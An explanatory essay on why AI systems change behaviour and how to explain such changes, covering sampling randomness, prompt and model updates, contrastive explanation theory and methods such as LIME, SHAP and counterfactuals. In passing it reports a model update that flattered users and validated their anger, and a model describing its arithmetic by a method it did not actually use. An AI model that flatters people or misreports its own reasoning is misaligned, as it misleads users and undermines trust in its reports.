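# Explaining to Users Why an AI System Changed Its Behaviour

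## Kinds of change and kinds of explanation

When an AI system starts to behave differently, the people who depend on it usually want to know why. For example, a bank's scoring system approves a loan in March and refuses the same applicant in June, or a chatbot that answered a question about a blood test last month now passes the same question to another model. The explanation may come from a statistical tool, the chatbot itself or a notice on the screen, and it may sound right without giving the real cause of the change.

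Users learn by experience which outputs to trust and how to read a system's warnings. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that this knowledge can still reflect an earlier state of the system after the system has changed. They also observe that explanation methods that account for time still mainly address the model's current decision, although a change involves at least two.

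### The model and the product around it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn an applicant's details into a credit score, or a stretch of text into the words that follow. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights. In most products the weights then stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model, so using a model does not by itself change it. The input is whatever the model receives each time it is used. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the input is text that engineers call the context. The user does not type much of this text. It can include the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), notes saved from earlier chats (memory), and documents that a search has fetched.

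Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. A lender adds a cut-off and a few fixed rules to its scoring model. A chatbot company adds instructions, filters, and routing software that decides which model handles each request. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one such system. Automated checks called classifiers run on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They review everything the model reads, including memory, files, and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. Depending on the classifier, the product then either blocks the request or re-runs it on a less capable model.

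### Six sources of change

The most obvious source of change is the user's own input. Our applicant took on a car loan in April, so the bank's model received a different debt figure in June. With language models, the input can change in ways the user would not count as a difference. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs of two small, now old models at their most predictable setting. gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it was perturbed. For llama3.1-8b, the figure rose from 9% to 27%.

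A hidden part of the input can change even when the user's prompts stay the same. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and withdrew the instruction on April 20. It had shipped alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the model, perhaps wrongly.

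An AI system's behaviour can also change by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for each candidate, and the software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, cautions that even this does not make the output fully repeatable. People testing a model on a hosted service cannot control its hardware or the way it batches requests, and where two tokens are almost tied, a single reversal can change the rest of the answer. Output varies much more above zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new answer. The wording may change without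 changing the substance. When the substance does change for this reason, the true explanation is that the draw came out differently, which few users would find satisfying.

A product can also switch to another mode or model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when subscribers to the Pro $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT currently moves them automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. The model behind an old conversation can also change. After OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, it told users that older chats now ran on GPT-5.5 equivalents and that "outputs may differ when you continue them".

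A system's behaviour can also change because its rules or thresholds change. Suppose the bank's model gives our applicant a score of 650 in both months, but the bank raises its cut-off from 640 to 660 in between. The applicant now falls below the cut-off, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a real example. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026 it announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Fable 5 could now answer a question about lab results that it would not have answered in June. The classifier is itself a small model with its own weights, so a changed rule and changed weights are not entirely separate here. But the announcement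 describes no change to the model that writes the answers, which is what matters to the user.

Finally, the developer may update the main model's weights, sometimes without changing its name. OpenAI did this to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

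### One symptom, several causes

Nothing on the user's side need distinguish these cases. The applicant sees a refusal whether her debts rose, the bank moved its cut-off or an engineer installed a new model. (Chance is the least likely culprit in a credit score, since most scoring models make no random draw when they run. In a chatbot it is always a candidate.)

The Claude Code episode shows that even the developer can find it hard to sort changes by kind. There were three changes, none of them to the model's weights, and the April prompt line was the last. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which was a change of mode. On March 26, it shipped a feature meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn, so the model continued working without the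 record of why it had made its earlier choices. This was a change in hidden input, which users experienced as forgetfulness and repetition. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", in Anthropic's words. The company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, its internal tests did not reproduce the problems, and it took over a week to trace the bug.

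A user can also encounter several causes of change within a week. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, patched the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Someone who asked the same question every day would have received answers from the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with the patched system prompt, and then the old weights again.

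Sometimes a company hides a change on purpose. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety documentation disclosed that a safeguard against certain requests about advanced AI development was "not visible to the user". Press accounts differ on how it worked. Fortune (2026) described interventions that limited the model's effectiveness, while *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a silent move to a less capable model. On either account, a user could receive a weakened answer and mistake it for the model's best. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers criticised it, the company apologised and made the change visible.

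Philosophers use the term "update opacity" for part of this problem, users' inability to say why the current version of a model answers an input differently from an earlier one. Ferrario and Hatherley extend the idea beyond changes in the weights to changes in thresholds, data pipelines and interfaces, and they distinguish three reasons users may be unable to explain a change. The relevant information may never have been recorded, the user may be unable to access it at all or in time, or the user may have it but not understand it.

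### Three kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes afterwards. The developer, an auditor or the bank's analysts run the method on the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes on its internals. Many such methods fit a simpler, readable model to the behaviour of the complicated one. The result may be a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the output (existing debt took 40 points off the score, length of employment added 15), or a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have given a different output (with 2,000 less in debt, the applicant would have passed). These methods can only explain what they are applied to, so an attribution of the applicant's score has no entry for the bank's cut-off, which is outside the model.

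A stated rationale is the explanation a language model gives, in words, for its answer or action, such as a chatbot's reply when a user asks why it changed its mind. The chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before an answer, is also a stated rationale. The model generates this text as it does any other, token by token, from its weights and context. The weights and context may contain no record of a change to the system prompt.

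A structured explanation, such as the reason codes on a loan refusal, has a fixed form that software fills in from the system's records. When the product switches models, Claude's interface shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. Programmers who connect to Claude directly get a machine-readable version. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a declined request comes back with a stop reason and a category naming the policy area. Because the part of the product that made the switch can supply this record, the record may be accurate about the event even if nobody understands the model's internals. But it holds only what the designers chose to include. A user cannot learn from a category such as "biology" alone which sentence in which attached file set off the classifier.

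### Three tests

An explanation of a change should first address why the change happened. The applicant is asking a bi-factual question, which compares two things that both happened. She wants to know why the June decision differed from the one in March. Suppose the bank tells her that existing debt counted most heavily against her. That may be true of the June decision, but if her debt was the same in March, it cannot explain the change, and she will pay down a loan for no good reason.

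The second test is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that researchers still use in 2026. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Changes in a whole product need a slightly broader definition of faithfulness, because the cause may be a filter or a cut-off that involves no reasoning by the model. In these cases, a faithful explanation reports what produced the output, wherever in the system that was.

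Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it, so people's ratings measure plausibility. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some input, and a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility, describing it as an incentive of the explainer and calling its pursuit in AI explanations an ethical issue.

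An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the computation it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the answer while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The traced computation is a much more faithful account, though it captures only a fraction of what the model does. It is also no use to an ordinary reader, because even the researchers needed a few hours to understand such a trace for a prompt of a few dozen words.

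Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) tested a similar contrast in *The Who in Explainable AI* with 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no AI background. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three took the same actions, chosen by one algorithm that gave each possible move a numerical value and picked the highest. One robot gave human-sounding reasons, which a separate neural network had generated with no guarantee that they matched the calculation. Another only announced each move, and the third displayed the values. Participants ranked the robots on qualities such as understandability and intelligence. Overall, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the reason-giving robot as for the announcing robot, and 2.66 times as high for the announcing robot as for the one that displayed the values.

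The experiment put the numbers at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately left them unlabelled, so participants could not tell which value went with which move. A better display might have produced more favourable results. Also, on four of the five qualities, participants without an AI background showed no clear preference for reasons over bare announcements.

Rankings of this kind also leave open the third test, which is whether users understand the explanation and act better because of it, not just whether they like it. Microsoft's *Guideline 11*, written for designers of AI products, recommends making explanations available but warns that the mere presence of one raises trust and may lead people to rely on a system when it is wrong. Better evidence would be that users predict the system's behaviour more accurately, catch more of its errors, or take a sensible next step, such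 as rewording a request that a filter had misclassified.

Even that evidence would not show whether the explanation was true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights show what drove the model.

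## What a person asks when they ask why a system changed

A why-question usually contains a comparison, and the same question can imply different comparisons. In 1981 the philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist had presumably wondered why he robbed anything at all. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) retells the story and applies the philosophy behind it to AI.

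Bas van Fraassen had described the general form of such questions a year earlier. Someone who asks why has in mind a topic (what happened) and a contrast class (the alternatives to compare it with). They assume the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and want an answer relevant to that comparison. Our loan applicant's topic is the refusal in June. She may be comparing it with the approval she expected, with her neighbour's successful application or with her own approval in March. People often leave the alternative unsaid, so the bank has to work out which one she means.

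Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. Shan reviews the dispute in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, including the view that it is merely about language. Anyone who asks why a system changed has already named a comparison, so the dispute doesn't affect questions about change.

### The Difference Condition

The same event can need different explanations for different comparisons. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. That difference may be because the Indian government had failed to build up food reserves.

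Lipton's rule for such cases is the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite something that helped cause P and had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. For the applicant, P is the refusal in June, and Q is a refusal in March, which did not happen. The bank therefore has to name something that helped cause the June refusal and had no counterpart behind the March approval, so it cannot cite debt that was the same in both months.

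Lewis's *Causal Explanation* had proposed a slightly different rule, that an explanation should cite a part of the event's causal history that would not have been part of the alternative's. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. His liking for places with good friends doesn't explain the choice, because it would also have been a reason to go to Oxford.

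Lipton objects that this rule accepts too many causes as explanations. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation still would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash over Oxford. The applicant's debt raises the same problem. Debt she owed in June could not have caused a refusal in March, so it passes Lewis's test even if she owed as much in March. Lipton's rule would exclude the debt in that case because he compares what actually happened in the two months.

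Lipton also thinks that when people mention an actual case, it often stands in for a possible one. The applicant who mentions March may want to know what would have had to be different in June for the bank to approve her. That question is vague, since many things could have been different. Mentioning March narrows the question by holding fixed everything that was the same in both months, even if she doesn't know what those things were. This is useful to someone who cannot inspect the bank's model. But the March facts are a reliable guide to getting a loan only while the bank still uses the March model.

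The Difference Condition has gaps. Lipton acknowledges that real cases seldom involve only one causal difference, and he leaves open what to say when several work together or against each other. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, adds that one cause sometimes explains both halves of a contrast. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails, and there is no second history without the bias. Lipton observes that his model works smoothly only where there are two actual instances to compare. A change over time provides two such instances, so Sober's objection has less force here, at least where chance is not involved.

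### Four types of question

Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber (2002), who divide explanatory questions into four types:

- **Plain fact:** Why does object a have property P? (Why did the bank refuse me?)
- **P-contrast:** Why does object a have property P rather than property Q? (Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?)
- **O-contrast:** Why does object a have property P while object b has property Q? (Why did the bank refuse me and approve my neighbour?)
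- **T-contrast:** Why does object a have property P at one time and property Q at another? (Why did the bank refuse me in June when it approved me in March?)

A question about changed behaviour is normally a T-contrast, which compares the same object at two times. The question doesn't identify which object changed, though. The applicant may have changed between March and June, or the bank's model may have, and she is asking partly because she can't tell which.

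### Is the contrast doing any work?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" only asks "why P and not Q?". On his view, a bank that explains why it refused an applicant has also explained why it didn't approve them, because a refusal rules out an approval.

Lipton's reply starts from cases where the two outcomes could both occur. Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's illness did not protect Jones, so explaining why Smith fell ill does not by itself explain why Jones stayed well. But the fact that only Smith had untreated syphilis easily explains the contrast. The applicant's question has the same form, since the bank could have refused her in both months.

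Sober shows that Temple's reading also has trouble when the outcomes do exclude each other. Suppose the bank can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a human reviewer. "Refused and not approved" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as "refused", and so is "refused and not referred". On Temple's reading, asking why the bank refused an applicant rather than approving her is therefore the same as asking why it refused her rather than referring her. But the answers could easily differ. The bank might have decided against approval because her score was too low, and against referral because she had left out her payslips.

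According to Miller, Lipton says that explaining "P and not Q" would take a full explanation of each part, but people can often answer the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" with much less. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from features such as legs and wings. Someone who knows only the number of wings can explain why it labelled an image a bee rather than a fly, because a bee has four wings and a fly has two.

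Temple could answer that a full explanation of both parts would contain the difference. This is true, but if a bank sent the applicant the complete workings of both decisions, she would have to find the difference herself. Lewis says that one way to explain something badly is to give people information in a form from which they can't disentangle the part they wanted.

### Miller's account: one situation or two

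Miller defines the Difference Condition formally using structural causal models, a framework from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In this framework, a model, M, consists of variables and functions. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and the functions determine the values of the rest. A context, u, is a full set of these outside values. For an AI system, M is the algorithm and u is in effect its input. The pair (M, u) is called a situation.

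"Why P rather than Q?" concerns one situation, in which P happened and Q did not. Miller calls this a counterfactual question. To answer it, someone has to find a hypothetical change within M that would have produced Q. (If nothing in M could produce Q, Miller thinks the right response is to explain that Q was never possible.)

The bi-factual question, "Why P here but Q there?", concerns two situations, (M, u) and (M′, u′). It is simpler to answer in one respect, because P and Q both happened and nobody needs to invent a hypothetical case. When Miller wrote the paper, he knew of no work on AI that addressed this question, though there was some demand for it. In a study he cites, clinicians using a diagnostic system in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms whose diagnoses might differ.

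Miller then needs a definition of cause, which he also takes from Halpern and Pearl. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both hold in the situation.
2. If the facts had been different in some way, with certain other variables kept at their actual values, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.

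For a bi-factual question, the cause is a pair, and each half contains causes, or parts of causes, of what happened in one of the two situations. The Difference Condition requires that the two halves have nothing in common. The pair must also be as large as possible, so that it includes every relevant difference.

In a toy version of this example, the bank's old model scores each applicant as 3 × income + history, where history is a number for the applicant's credit record, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 10. In March the applicant has an income of 3 and a history of 2, so she scores 11 and gets the loan.

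Suppose first that only u differs. The bank keeps the old model, but by June her income has fallen to 2, which gives a score of 8 and a refusal. The pair is her income of 2 in June and 3 in March. Her history affected both results, but it was the same in both months, so it doesn't explain the change. In this case, "your income fell" is a good explanation.

Next, suppose that only M differs. Her income stays at 3, but the bank installs a new model that computes 2 × income + history. She again scores 8, and the bank refuses her. Now the pair contains nothing about her at all. It consists of the two functions, one that tripled her income and one that only doubles it. (This is the case for which philosophers coined the term "update opacity".)

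When a system's functions and inputs have both changed, the explanation includes both changes. The new model may have inputs that the old one lacked. In one of Miller's examples, the old program returns "unknown" for a bee with five legs, while an extended program that also receives human labels returns "bee". The explanation includes both the new function and the label.

### One refusal with two changes behind it

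In the full version of the loan example, the applicant's income falls to 2 and the bank also installs the new model. Her June score is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The table shows what her score would have been under each combination of income and model.

| | Income 3 | Income 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model: 3 × income + history** | 11, approved (March) | 8, refused |
| **New model: 2 × income + history** | 8, refused | 6, refused (June) |

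A common test for a cause, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Neither the change in her income nor the change of model passes. With her March income under the new model, or her June income under the old one, she still scores 8 and the bank refuses her. At least one of the changes must have mattered, because reversing both returns her score to 11. The test fails here because each change alone was enough for the bank to refuse her.

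Miller's definition works here because his test for a cause allows any alternative value. The but-for test above used only the March income of 3. An income of 4 would have given her 10 points and an approval in June, so her income of 2 was a cause of the refusal. The pair must be as large as possible, so it also has to include the change of model. Miller doesn't claim to prove his definition correct, but he shows that it has a sensible property. Replacing the March half of the pair with the June half turns the March approval into a refusal, and the reverse swap turns the June refusal into an approval.

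The definition does not divide responsibility between the two changes, though the applicant might well want to know how much each contributed. Her score fell by 5 points. If her income falls first, that lowers her score by 3 points (from 11 to 8), and the new model then lowers it by 2 (from 8 to 6). If the model changes first, that lowers her score by 3, and the fall in income then lowers it by 2. So whichever change is calculated first gets the larger share.

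This happens because the changes overlap. Each lowers the result by 3 points alone, but together they lower it by 5 instead of 6, since the new model's smaller multiplier applies to a smaller income. The arithmetic doesn't determine which change should count for one point less. Averaging over the two orders assigns 2.5 points to each change. Many feature attributions also average over orders to divide a score among inputs.

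An even split may be a fair way to divide the change in score, but the applicant asked about the refusal. Consider a man with the same incomes in both months and a history of 4. He scores 13 in March and 8 in June. His score also falls by 5, which again splits into 2.5 for each change. But either change alone would have left him with exactly 10 points and an approval. Both changes were therefore necessary for his refusal, whereas either one was sufficient for hers. The shares are the same in both cases, so they don't show this difference.

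### Why "your income fell" misleads

Suppose the bank tells the woman, "We refused you because your income fell." Her income did fall, and the fall would have been enough for the old model to refuse her. She would conclude that she could get the loan by returning to her March income. But with a history of 2, she now needs an income of 4, a third more than she earned in March. The old model would have required only about 2.7.

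The same sentence would be good advice for the man with the history of 4, because an income of 3 gets him exactly 10 points under the new model. He might reasonably act on it without learning that the model had changed.

Telling the woman "We refused you because we changed our model" would mislead her in the other direction. She might think the old model would have approved her in June, but it would have given her 8. A complaint asking the bank to apply the old rules would not change the decision.

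Another problem with telling her only about her income is that she already knows it. Miller follows Halpern and Pearl in distinguishing a cause from an explanation, which has to supply something the person was unsure of. The applicant knows what she earned in March and in June, but she doesn't know that the model changed.

A good answer would be something like this: "Your income was lower in June, and we had also started to give income less weight. Either change alone would have led us to refuse you. With your current credit history, you would now need an income of 4." The last sentence answers a different question from the first two. To explain why June differed from March, the bank has to compare two situations. To tell her what would get her a loan now, it has to find a hypothetical input that the new model would approve. Lipton's idea of using an actual case as a stand-in for a possible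 one fails here, because the March approval was made under rules that no longer apply.

### When the only difference is chance

A chatbot may answer yes on Monday and no on Tuesday with the same model and the same input, because the software picks among possible answers at random. In Miller's framework, the functions and the context together determine the output, so the same functions and context can't give both answers. The framework can cover this case only if the random draw counts as part of the context.

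Suppose the chatbot answers yes with probability 0.7. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is below 0.7. It draws 0.41 on Monday and answers yes, then draws 0.82 on Tuesday and does not. The two draws are the pair that Miller's definition requires, though this is unsatisfying to a user.

Sober argues that a hypothesis can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes the thing that happened more probable than the alternative. If 20% of the balls in an urn are green and the rest are red, the contents of the urn don't explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a red one. On this account, if the chatbot was more likely to answer yes than no on both days, those odds can explain why it answered yes rather than no on Monday, but not why it answered no rather than yes on Tuesday.

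Sober's condition gives a stronger result when applied to the change itself. If the two possible answers have chances of 0.7 and 0.3, the chance that two independent answers differ is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, and the chance that they match is 0.58. With only two possible answers and the same odds each day, the answers are never more likely to differ than to match, and the two outcomes are equally likely only when the odds are even. Under Sober's condition, then, the odds can never explain why the two answers differed rather than matched.

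An answer can be phrased in so many ways that two replies may be almost certain to differ in wording, as in the higher-temperature runs described earlier. The fact that the chatbot samples its words is a good explanation for someone who asks why it phrased its reply differently this time, but a poor one for someone who asks why a yes turned into a no.

Sober's main claim is that a true deterministic hypothesis does better than a probabilistic one, because it explains every contrast of this kind. Engineers can sometimes find a deterministic hypothesis. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an engineer who had kept the seeds and could reproduce everything else about the two runs could show exactly why each run gave the answer it did. But the user wants to know whether her question or the chatbot changed, and as Lewis notes, no amount of correct information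 will satisfy someone if it addresses the wrong question.

Lewis also points out that negative information can explain. In his example, a CIA agent was present when a foreign leader dropped dead, and the explanation is coincidence. Similarly, the company could tell the chatbot's user that nothing changed in her question, the chatbot's instructions or the model, and that this question gets a no about three times in ten. She would then know not to keep looking for a hidden cause or rely on a single answer. To say this honestly, the company would first have to check that everything else had stayed the same and run the question enough times to estimate the odds.

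### When the answer stays the same but the reasons change

Miller's definition also covers cases where the two outcomes are identical. He describes a small model in which one variable, R, takes the larger of two values, P and Q. In the updated model, Q is gone and R equals P. When P is 1 and Q is 0, R is 1 in both models, so the final output is also the same. The pair contains only the old and new functions for R, which correctly explains what changed in the model.

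People do ask about such cases when they expected a difference. Suppose another applicant has a history of 0. In March her income is 3, and the old model gives her a score of 9, one point short of approval. By June her income has risen to 4, which would have given her 12 under the old model. The new model gives her 8, and the bank refuses her again. She wants to know why her higher income made no difference.

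Here Miller's definition gives a correct but awkward answer. The pair contains both incomes and both functions, but doesn't show whether each change helped or hurt her. An income of 4 even counts as a cause of the June refusal, since an income of 5 would have got her the loan. This is one of the cases Lipton left open, in which the differences work against each other. A useful explanation would have to add that the raise helped her application but the change of model hurt it more.

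Experimenters have also altered a system's explanations while keeping its outputs the same. In the bank's case, few people would know to ask about a change that left their result the same. If this applicant's income had stayed at 3, she would have received the same refusal in March and June, without learning that the income she needed had risen from about 3.3 to 5.

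## Whether after-the-fact explanations are true to the model

The bank in the loan example could explain its two models by printing two short formulas. Real scoring models can combine hundreds of features in ways nobody can follow, so analysts turn to post hoc methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. These methods can give different results for the same decision, partly because they are designed to answer different questions.

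### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near any one input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a message, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model, called a local surrogate, to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. LIME presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

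LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). f is the original model, π measures how close each copy is to the original input, and L is the error of g's predictions weighted by that closeness. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

With numerical data like the bank's, LIME can add random noise to each number instead of deleting anything. The bank's old model is 3 × income + history, so its surrogate would have weights of about 3 for income and 1 for history, while the new model's surrogate would have weights of about 2 and 1. Comparing the two surrogates would correctly show that the bank now gives income less weight, but not that the applicant's income had fallen.

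LIME can reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

They also acknowledge the method's limits. If a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The choice of units also matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important image patches cannot explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

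### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) divides a model's output among its features using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the applicant. It then adds her features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order can matter, so the method averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

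For a model with M features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose the two features are independent and the bank's average applicant has an income of 2 and a history of 2. In March, the base value is 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. Our applicant has an income of 3, and revealing it raises the expected score from 8 to 11, whether or not her history is already known. So income gets ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3 points. Her history of 2 is average, so it gets 0. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

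| | Base value | Income | History | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March: old model, income 3** | 8 | +3 | 0 | 11 |
| **June: new model, income 2** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The applicant's score fell by 5 points. Income accounts for 3 of them, and the other 2 come from the base value, which fell because the new model gives the average applicant a lower score. A chart of the features alone would leave out those 2 points, and the applicant could easily conclude that her income accounted for the whole drop.

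The split also depends on the other applicants. If the average income had been 3 instead of 2, the base value would have fallen from 11 to 8 and the income attribution from 0 to −2, so income would account for 2 of the 5 points and the base value for 3. Both splits are correct SHAP calculations for the same woman and the same two models.

Even the income share mixes two causes. If her income had stayed at 3, the average had stayed at 2, and only the model had changed, her income attribution would have fallen from 3 to 2. She might conclude that her income had dropped or that the bank had recorded it wrongly.

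Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the output among the features has three properties they consider desirable. One of these, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not go down. This is useful for comparing versions, but it covers only the direction of the change and assumes that the applicant's details and the reference data stay the same.

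### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations because people can use them without understanding the model. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have been enough.

To find such a statement, the software keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term measures how far the new output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The software increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

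The explanation then depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what changes would have made it average. A plain squared distance changed the student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible, and barely changed the exam score. A distance that allowed for each feature's usual spread and favoured changing few features kept the grade average the same and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4.

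Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered input, but an explanation that passes this check can still leave out most of what matters. In June, our applicant could have got the loan with an income of 4, with a history of 6, or with an income of 3 and a history of 4. If the bank told her only the first, she would not learn that her history mattered. For the same reason, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

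The choice of algorithm adds further variation. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that very similar methods can produce clearly different counterfactuals for the same case. Stefanowski and colleagues have run several methods and discarded any result that another beats across the criteria. This gives a better selection, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

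### Does the explanation change when the model does?

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after.

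Two methods passed the test: plain gradient maps, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and GradCAM. Their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was randomised. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar pictures.

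The results for a third group were harder to interpret. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, no longer matched the original, and a person looking at the picture could have missed the difference.

A second test used networks trained on images whose labels had been shuffled, so that the labels had no real connection to the images. The networks memorised the training labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Even so, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

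These experiments used image classifiers that are now old, and later work complicated the results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the test depends on the data. On images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

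The original failures may therefore be due partly to the images as well as the methods. If a photograph contains one prominent object, many different procedures will highlight it. But the test is still worth running before using a method to explain an update. Randomising all the weights is about as large an update as a model can have, and a method that gives the same picture before and after that change is unlikely to help explain a smaller one. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a method could respond to full randomisation and still miss the effects of routine retraining.

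### Same decisions, different explanations

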